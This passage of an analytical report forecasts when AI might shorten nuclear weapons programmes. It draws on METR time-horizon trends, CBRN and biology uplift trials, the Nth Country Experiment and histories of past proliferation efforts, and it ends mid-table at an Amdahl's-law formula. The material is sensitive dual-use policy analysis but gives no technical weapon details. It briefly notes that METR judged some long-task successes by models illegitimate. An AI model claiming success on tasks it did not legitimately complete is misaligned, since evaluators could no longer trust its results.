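The estimated growth rate is more robust to reanalysis than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to 1.2 doublings or about four months of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it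 had, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which covers 228 tasks and 26 models, the statistician Fithian (2026) finds that the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, because difficulty for AI hardly changes over that range. It was much easier for models to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time that includes progress over that range may therefore be too short. Outside the range, the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is close to the one METR assumes, which is reassuring for current models, at least up to the longest tasks in the data.

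Long tasks introduce further measurement errors. According to Metavert, METR reviewed the runs it had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. METR (2026) also found that fixing one modelling mistake lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. A 20% error is a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress. This matters when comparing two models, but it is small compared with a tenfold uncertainty in H*.

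### Whether progress is speeding up

The crossing formula assumes a constant doubling time. If AI helps build better AI, each doubling could take less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. The horizon would then reach 2,000 hours in 16 months instead of 20. The same assumption produces an infinite horizon after 36 months, so it is unsuitable for long-range projections.

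Confidential information that METR studied at Anthropic provides some evidence that AI progress is accelerating there. METR's main estimate, reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and they now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

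OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site.

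Dividing the doubling time by seven would be a mistake. Techkoll reports that neither METR's capability index nor the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, shows a matching break in 2026. Loss also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, and METR finds the acceleration in that curve less clear.

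The sudden fall in loss may also be a one-time event. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would explain the fall without any continuing acceleration. Even if the acceleration continues, forecasters can't use the loss series to predict when AI will advance nuclear weapons knowledge, because nobody knows what loss on OpenAI's code corresponds to a given engineering ability.

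The capability indices did speed up earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, attributes the 2024 change to OpenAI and finds a similar one at Anthropic in late 2025. In this account, each company roughly doubled its rate of progress once, perhaps when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. A single jump of that kind changes only d, so the formula still works afterwards. The essay *General capability* is more sceptical. It suggests that the indices may share an error because people design benchmarks around the models that exist at the time, which would make agreement between the indices weaker evidence than it appears.

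### Price and open-weight models

The crossing calculation gives only a capability date. The access date also depends on price and availability.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today will cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Some prices have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

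This probably matters little to a state, because even the million dollars is small next to the cost of an enrichment plant. It matters more to a poorly funded group, but such a group would still lack fissile material. Cheap computation also lets a user try the same problem thousands of times, but that helps only if the user can tell which attempt is right.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. If the lag stays constant, someone who relies on open weights will get each capability that many months after the best closed models reach it. A six-month lag, for example, would move the July 2028 crossing to January 2029. At the latest rate, the leading closed model's horizon would grow about threefold over those six months, so even a short lag can mean a large gap in ability.

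Safeguards on closed models can therefore provide a delay of about the length of the lag, unless something else stops open-weight models from catching up. The lag might grow if Chinese developers lost access to advanced chips. It might also be longer in specialised nuclear work than on popular benchmarks, which developers have more reason to target.

### Why software progress may not carry over

The trend comes mostly from tasks that a program can mark. Reinforcement learning works well on these tasks because the model can practise millions of times and get immediate feedback. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that this has opened a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.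 If they are right, a nuclear forecast based on software will be too early, especially for work that relies most on judgement.

A study by Epoch AI supports them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own research, and graders marked the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

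The scores give a reason to doubt projections from a general index. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models of roughly equal general ability can differ by 17 points in ordinary research work, they could also differ widely in reactor engineering.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, however, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release, to be a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought it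 unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the two companies, at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the projected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate works out to about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

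Critics have replied that the capability index may be the wrong starting point, that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of the other two companies', and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, since a perfect worker would complete at most 80% of the tasks if one in five were impossible. They would not explain why the gap would grow, unless employees also began setting harder tasks as the models improved, which is plausible.

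### The case that physics comes as a by-product

Allison and Herzog answer the point about scarce nuclear data by arguing that general models pick up specialist skills without anyone aiming for them. METR's measurements give this argument some support. METR found similar exponential trends, at different levels, in fields other than software, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A field that starts far behind may therefore reach a given level late while still improving at a similar rate.

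The most striking 2026 result close to physics is a mathematical proof. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Nobody trained the agents specifically for fluid dynamics, so the result counts in favour of the by-product argument. But formal proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check. They also don't test whether AI can decide which effects to leave out of a simulation of a real system, or judge whether the measurements used for comparison are any good, as an engineer must.

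Nuclear work contains both kinds of task. Simulation software can be checked against published measurements, so models should improve at writing and correcting it at roughly the software rate. An operating enrichment plant also produces measurements, but slowly, and they belong to the operator. Weaponisation offers the least feedback, because the relevant data are secret and a full test is expensive and hard to hide. A latent state would therefore have to rely on whatever skill carries over from public science.

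A forecaster can put this uncertainty into the formula by adding a factor k, the number of times shorter a model's horizon is in the nuclear task than in METR's software tasks:

t = d × log2(k × H*/H0)

If k is 1, the 2,000-hour crossing still comes in July 2028 at the latest doubling rate. If k is 33, as in Naam's comparison with OpenAI, the crossing takes five more doublings and comes in early 2030. If nuclear ability also grows more slowly, d is longer and the crossing comes later still. For well-defined calculations, k could be below 1.

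No public study from 2026 appears to have timed nuclear engineers and AI models on the same tasks, so k is a guess. A national laboratory could measure it for civilian work using METR's method for software, by paying engineers to do unclassified tasks and then giving the same tasks to models. Only a government with a weapons laboratory could measure it for weaponisation.

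## Experiments on what knowledge lets people do

Test scores and time horizons measure what a model can do alone, but a weapons programme depends on what people can do with the model's help. The only direct way to measure that is to set people a task, give some of them the model and compare the results. Most experiments of this kind have been in biology. The most informative nuclear experiment took place in the 1960s and involved no AI, but it tested the closely related question of how far a few capable people can get on written knowledge alone.

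### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested its first bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", whichever state would be next. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how much such a country could achieve from published science. The project ran from May 1964 to April 1967, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified parts of the project's records.

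Livermore gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three knew only public information about how nuclear weapons worked. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small country significant influence in foreign affairs, and they could use open literature and the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members could not inadvertently reveal through their expressions that the physicists were on the right track.

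The Nth Country study was supposed to last a year but took three. In a late 1967 State Department memo, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton told colleagues that the physicists, working part-time, had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". James Frank, the veteran Livermore designer who edited the final report, told them the design would have worked.

The effort took about three person-years, according to the records. If that is typical, a first design on paper is a small part of a weapons programme. Even a perfect AI designer could save a similar team three years at most, and would save no time if obtaining fissile material took longer than the design. Three years may be an overestimate, because two reviewers pointed out that the physicists had picked the more interesting scientific problem, whereas a government might prefer quick results.

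The result may also overstate what people can do with paper knowledge alone. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and Livermore had selected them for independent research. They worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report discusses possible security leaks that they noticed there and in the open literature. Livermore also ran the experiment with only one team, so nobody knows how often a similar team would fail. AI might make the most difference by letting a country whose physicists are competent but not exceptional do the same work.

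The experiment left out most of a weapons programme. Nobody produced fissile material or built the device, and the only test was hypothetical. According to an estimate in an appendix to the report, facilities to make the material would cost about $60 million (roughly $600 million in today's money), plus $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. The physicists also did not have to hide from inspectors or foreign intelligence agencies.

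Frank warned against the popular belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. The physicists had spent three years acquiring that understanding, and they had not needed any of the workshop skill that tacit knowledge consists of.

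### The one nuclear trial of AI

Amazon published a controlled trial of AI in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The 527 participants, who had little or no relevant training, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. In the nuclear part, 44 people used an ordinary search engine, 46 used an unreleased AI model, and 45 worked without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

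An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. No nuclear score met that standard, but the specialists rated 26% of the AI-assisted nuclear work as expert-level or better. A model can therefore give expert-quality instruction without improving its user's plan measurably more than a search engine would.

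But the nuclear task covered only obtaining and moving fissile material, not weapons design, enrichment or weaponisation, so the result has little bearing on states. The trial also excluded anyone who had taken more than two courses in nuclear science, which would have ruled out all of a latent state's engineers. Gupta and colleagues reasoned that skilled people can already plan an attack without AI, and that most companies' safety policies concern novices.

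The trial could also have missed a moderate effect. With groups of this size, it could reliably detect only gains of about half a standard deviation or more, enough to lift an average plan above roughly 70% of those written without AI. The correction for testing many scores at once makes gains even harder to detect. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are specialists' guesses about what would have happened.

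Gupta and colleagues also list a 2024 trial in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts on a mixture of weapons types and found no significant uplift. They give no separate result for nuclear weapons.

### Why there is no public trial on weapons design

Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares people with and without AI on weapons design or enrichment. One reason is that US law treats weapons design information as "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they used only public sources. Livermore's physicists therefore needed security clearances for their experiment, and the government still withholds most of their report, including the list of what they read. A company would struggle to recruit a hundred students under those conditions, and it could not publish what they produced.

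Success would also be dangerous, because it would produce new designs and people who understood them. In most other fields, researchers avoid this by using a safe substitute. Biologists can ask novices to produce a harmless virus, which requires many of the same techniques as a dangerous one. For cyberattacks, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges. Civil reactor calculations would be safe to test, but weaponisation has no obvious harmless substitute, and only people with access to secrets could mark answers about it.

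A government laboratory could run such a trial in secret. Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, already has some practice with the method. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot study of an AI reasoning model, but the task was to make bacteria produce a particular molecule. The study had ten participants, too few to measure an effect, though the results tended to favour the AI group.

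### Written and practical tests in biology

Biology has what the nuclear field lacks, which is public evidence on the same kind of work from both written tests and a laboratory.

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) is a written test about practical problems in virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model has to identify every true one, so even specialists get low scores. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses only the questions without images, gives an expert score of 21.1% and describes the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

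In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) then tested how well novices perform with such models. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between AI and ordinary internet access. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks on a computer. Nearly all of these 47 worked under only one of the two conditions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22%.

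The laboratory evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models of mid-2025 with safety filters off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

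| Trial | What it measured | With AI | Internet only | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on eight sets of written and computer tasks | Over 17% | About 5% | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Completion of all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) |
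| Hong and colleagues | Success on a typical laboratory task, estimated from all five | – | – | Success rate 1.42 times as high (0.74 to 2.62) |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, far more than the laboratory trial's best estimate of 1.42. The researchers describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

The laboratory trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. So few people finished the core tasks that the interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a cut of three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times. Given how few succeeded with the internet alone, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. AI users did better on some intermediate measures. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps the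 researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

The gap between results on paper and in the laboratory came partly from the models, which often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and partly from the users. Novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work. Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss on a written molecular biology test, where the best model scored 49% alone and novices who could consult several models scored 25%.

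Other evidence is less reassuring. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of the institute's own tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, and AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first result is about writing a procedure, so it is closer to Zhang's result than to Hong's. The second counts against a pessimistic reading of Hong's trial, but it is hard to weigh without a comparison group's success rate.

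The models in both trials are also old. The best model in the laboratory trial was GPT-5, which arrived partway through. The longest time horizon has since doubled about four times. Better models would probably make fewer of the errors that held people up when choosing DNA sequences, but they would help less with a novice's unsteady hands. Anthropic judged in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical and biological weapons.

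Trials will probably keep lagging behind new models. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's organisers writes that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) records a participant's complaint that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

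### How far biology is a guide

The finding from the biology trials most likely to apply to nuclear weapons is that models do better on written tests than at helping people with physical work. Nuclear programmes also depend on hands-on skill, so a model that beats specialists on a nuclear test could still help only modestly in a workshop. Forecasters should therefore expect a delay between when a model passes a written test and when it shortens a programme, though the biology trials give no basis for estimating how long.

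The size of the effect measured in biology should not be used at all in forecasts about nuclear weapons. Gupta and colleagues tested one model with one method in four fields and got different results. The model gave material uplift on radiological plans until Amazon added safeguards, while biology gave the least cause for concern. Since the biology result did not predict the radiological one in the same study, it is unlikely to predict how much AI would help with an enrichment plant.

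Hong's novices each worked alone in a laboratory that was already built and stocked, whereas a nuclear programme has to build its plant and then needs hundreds of people to run it for years. But a large team has specialists who can catch a model's mistakes, which novices often couldn't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The novice trials could therefore understate how much AI would help a state with trained engineers.

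Biology also has far more public data. When Zhang and colleagues gave every participant in a virology design task the key scientific paper, the advantage of AI disappeared. Participants without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. The researchers suspect this happened because participants only had to read the relevant information instead of searching for it, although an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task. If they are right, much of AI's benefit in written biology tasks comes from finding and explaining published information. The key documents for designing nuclear weapons are secret, so a model would have to work out their contents, which none of these trials tested.

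The trial most relevant to a latent state would give AI to a team of experts working on something new. An author at METR wants researchers to start piloting such studies now, but warns that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when there is no established procedure for comparison.

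## What past weapons programmes show about the weight of knowledge

Forecasters have to rely on history because no experiment has followed a weapons effort from the decision to build to a finished device. States have spent between three and 33 years on such programmes. AI can save only the time lost to a lack of knowledge, so past programmes give forecasters some idea of how much time it could save. Scholars know roughly how long the programmes took but disagree about why some took so much longer than others, and the answer affects how much AI could help.

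### How long programmes have taken

The most useful list of past weapons programmes is in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) by the political scientist Hymans, who adapted an earlier dataset by Singh and Way. It has 17 programmes. A programme starts when a state decides to pursue the bomb, so states that only explored the idea do not count. It ends when the state first tests a nuclear weapon successfully, puts untested weapons into service (which is rare), or abandons the goal.

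| Group | Start year and length in years | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began before 1970, all successful | United States (1942) 3; Soviet Union (1945) 4; United Kingdom (1946) 6; France (1954) 6; China (1955) 9; Israel (1958) 15; India (1964) 10 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Began in 1970 or later, successful | Pakistan (1972) 18; South Africa (1974) 5; North Korea (1980) 29 | 17.3 | 18 |
| Began in 1970 or later, abandoned | Libya (1970) 33; South Korea (1970) 8; Yugoslavia (1974) 13; Brazil (1978) 12; Iraq (1982) 9; Syria (2001) 6 | 13.5 | 10.5 |
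| Unresolved when Hymans wrote | Iran (1985) 26 | – | – |

According to Hymans, successful programmes took about seven years if they began before 1970 and about 17 if they began later. The spread matters as much as the averages. Across all ten successes, the mean is 10.5 years, the median is 7.5 and the standard deviation is about eight. The 17-year average comes from only three countries, and without North Korea it would be 11.5 years. South Africa finished in five years, faster than Britain or France.

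Averages of successful programmes also leave out the years that other states spent pursuing a weapon without getting one. The programmes that began before 1970 took 53 years in total and produced seven successes, or one for every 7.6 years of effort. The later programmes had taken 159 years when Hymans compiled the list and had produced three, or one for every 53 years. The figure for later programmes exaggerates the technical difficulty, because some of them ended for other reasons. For example, Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and war ended Iraq's effort in 1991.

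Hymans calls the data "hardly unimpeachable". States hide this work, and it is still unclear when Syria's programme began or what it was for. Small choices about dates can also change the results. Hymans dates the end of North Korea's programme to its 2009 test because its 2006 test failed, which makes the programme three years longer. Other lists of weapons programmes use different dates but show the same trends.

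The slowdown is surprising because nearly all the states that began after 1970 already had years of experience with at least a research reactor. The exceptions, Libya and North Korea, got one soon afterwards. No programme on the list, including the American one, produced a weapon in under three years, although Reed and Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear establishment, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised country with enough talent, money and determination could do so.

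### Skills that written designs leave out

One explanation is that much of the necessary knowledge is never written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, use the history of the bomb and interviews with its designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They say that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapon would in an important sense be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to repeat something like the original process of discovery.

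Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence is a case of espionage, which they describe in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper account of their research. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet designers set out to copy it. They were among the best physicists in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the original.

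The Soviet case is about the closest historical parallel to a state receiving a perfect written answer from an AI system. It shows that such an answer does not reduce a programme to months. The answer may still have saved time, but nobody knows how long the Soviet Union would have taken without it. The country also had to produce plutonium after a devastating war, which may have determined how long the programme took regardless of what the designers knew.

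Britain's experience fits the theory less well. Britain also tried to copy the American bomb, and several of its scientists had worked on the original, so it had some of the experience the Soviet team lacked. It still took six years and produced a substantially different design. If tacit knowledge were the main cause of delay, Britain should have been faster than the Soviet Union. Priority and resources may explain why it was not.

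Mackenzie and Spinardi also found that the people who built the first bomb had badly misjudged which part would be hard. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the weapon would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Forecasters could repeat Wigner's mistake if they treat weaponisation as a physics problem that a model good at physics will soon solve.

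How far AI can replace tacit knowledge depends on why nobody has written it down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's description of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", which covers two cases. Where engineers never recorded the reason for a decision, a model with access to their working files might reconstruct it. Other tacit knowledge is manual skill, for which a chatbot is little use. The historical record doesn't show how much tacit knowledge is of each kind.

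By 1995 computers did much of the calculation in weapons design, but the American designers whom Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that human judgement was still necessary. At most a few dozen designers were fully experienced. The interviews are evidence that faster calculation alone is not enough. They are weaker evidence about current AI, because the programs of the time could run a simulation but could not criticise the plan behind it.

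The argument's proponents also acknowledge an exception. They found no reason why people willing to take short cuts could not finish a crude device fairly quickly, and they say South Africa did this to some extent. The experience a state needs therefore depends on how good a weapon it wants.

### Management and institutions

Hymans thinks the main cause of the slowdown is how leaders treat their scientists. His later essay *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) attributes the quick success of the first four nuclear powers largely to technical staff who controlled their own work, even in the Soviet Union. Most later attempts came from developing countries, many of which had neopatrimonial institutions. Power in such states is personal, and little stops a ruler from overruling engineers or promoting loyal people over competent ones. Rulers are likely to interfere more when they want the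 bomb more.

Iraq, the main example, spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Hymans attributes this to leaders' distrust, which wore down an initially enthusiastic team, and to a growing dependence on unreliable foreign suppliers. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also tried to make a single bomb within months from highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied years earlier. This effort also ran into technical problems and made almost no progress, even though Iraq already had fissile material, which is usually the main obstacle.

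China was poor, isolated and in political turmoil, but it tested a nuclear weapon after nine years, three years ahead of its own target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and put expertise ahead of political loyalty. Hymans argues that with a merely competent manager, China would not have finished before the Cultural Revolution, when the authorities sent many scientists to work on farms.

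Hymans answers some of the obvious alternative explanations. The non-proliferation treaty cannot be the main cause, because inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown began long before then. Poverty does not explain it either, since the states that succeeded had lower average incomes per person when they started than the states that failed.

However, the management theory is hard to test. Hibbs (2013) notes in a review of the book that the evidence comes from four detailed case studies. China fits the theory only because of one exceptional manager. If a manager, good or bad, can outweigh the effects of how a state is governed, the theory is compatible with almost any outcome. States with personal rule may also have had weaker industries, which would slow a programme however well its leaders behaved.

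If Hymans is right, AI would save less time than the length of past programmes suggests. A ruler who ignores engineers can also ignore an AI model, and better technical advice would not restore a workforce's morale. AI might still help such a state indirectly by letting a smaller team do the work, so that the ruler would have to trust fewer people, but no known programme has tried this.

### Absorbing technology from outside

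AI would come to most states from abroad, like the nuclear technology that earlier programmes bought or stole. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), explains why such technology has often disappointed its recipients. He divides its spread into four stages. In diffusion, new users gain access to the technology; in adoption, they put it into regular use; in integration, they change the rest of the programme to fit it; and in stabilisation, other states respond with measures such as arms control. A recipient can gain access to a technology easily and still fail to benefit because it lacks "absorption capacity", meaning the money, industry, organisation and freedom to experiment needed to use it.

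States transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, and Montgomery judges that these transfers had limited success. His main case is the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who took enrichment plans from a European company and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and omitted the designers' reasons for their choices. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how to use what they had bought. The trade also exposed the network to Western intelligence agencies, which eventually shut it down.

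This case allows a rough estimate of how much poor knowledge can delay a programme. Montgomery cites a calculation by the scholar Scott Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete its enrichment design, while countries that developed their own designs took two on average. The comparison is imperfect because the designs differed. But if every delay in the enrichment design delayed the whole programme, better engineering judgement at the start could have saved Pakistan up to four of its 18 years, or 22%.

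North Korea is a partial exception. It chose better technology than Iran or Libya and moved quickly to make the parts itself, which probably enlarged its arsenal. But it did not get its first weapon any sooner, because its first test used plutonium and Khan's network supplied technology for enriching uranium.

Other scholars treat foreign help as more dangerous. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* builds a formal model on the assumption that assistance shortens the time to a weapon. *Supply to Deny* notes that recent studies link many forms of nuclear assistance to a higher chance of the recipient pursuing weapons, but argues that supply has also strengthened non-proliferation. None of this directly contradicts Montgomery, since assistance could lead more states to start a programme and still slow down the ones that rely on it.

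Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI spreads differently from specialised hardware. It is already in commercial use almost everywhere, it improves quickly, and it may pass on tacit knowledge automatically, whereas Khan's customers got drawings but no one to teach them. Allison and Herzog add that states which once thought a bomb too complicated might come to see it as feasible, so AI could affect whether a state starts a programme as well as how long the programme takes.

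This answers Montgomery's argument about adoption well but is less convincing on integration. Khan's customers obtained the technology without much trouble and then could not build a working industry around it, and a state with an excellent chatbot could have the same problem. A model can also explain a design choice only if it has access to the reason or can infer it, and the reasons behind weapons and enrichment designs are mostly secret. On the other hand, a model, unlike a blueprint, can suggest what to check next when something goes wrong, and a team with trained engineers could try its suggestions and discard the bad ones.

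### States that had the knowledge and stopped

Some of the most capable states do not appear in the table because they never made a firm decision to build. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as countries that explored nuclear weapons but went no further, apparently for lack of a clear motive. Sweden's work was much more advanced than Japan's. Dalton (2026) likewise says Italy and Sweden considered a bomb between the 1960s and the 1980s but shelved the idea, while the United States was strengthening alliances and institutions to discourage such programmes.

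Civil nuclear power provides similar evidence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) concludes that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead countries even to pursue a weapon. Running reactors gives a country many trained people, yet most countries that have run them have not tried to make a bomb. More nuclear knowledge, whether from universities or from AI, therefore doesn't translate directly into more weapons programmes.

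Latent states provide much less evidence about how long a programme would take. Some analysts say that more than forty countries could build a weapon within a few years, but Hymans doubts it because recent programmes have gone so badly. His scepticism may not apply to countries such as Japan, since most of the slow programmes belonged to developing countries and many industrialised countries that might have finished quickly chose not to start. The 17-year average describes the states that tried after 1970. A forecaster should not apply it to a latent state with strong institutions and a nuclear industry, which Hymans's own theory predicts would do better.

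States' restraint may not last either. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) criticises most research for treating the causes of proliferation as constant since 1945, even though nuclear technology has become easier to obtain and the strategic environment has changed. A latent state that lost confidence in an ally might decide to build weapons for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI would then affect how long the programme took.

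### A formula for the time AI could save

A simple formula shows how much faster a programme could become. Let f be the share of the critical path that consists of knowledge work, such as research, design, calculation and finding faults. Let s be the factor by which AI speeds up that work. If nothing else changes, the whole programme becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much a faster component will speed up a whole computer. The term 1 − f is the share of the programme's original length that AI does not shorten, and f/s is the share that the knowledge work still takes. The new length is the old length divided by S.

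Suppose AI makes knowledge work ten times as fast in a programme that would otherwise take ten years. If knowledge work takes up 30% of the critical path, its three years shrink to 0.3 and the other seven are unchanged. The programme then takes 7.3 years, so S is about 1.4. If the share is 60%, the programme takes 4.6 years and S is about 2.2.

| Knowledge share of the critical path (f) | AI doubles the speed (s = 2) | Ten times as fast (s = 10) | Instant knowledge work (s unlimited) |
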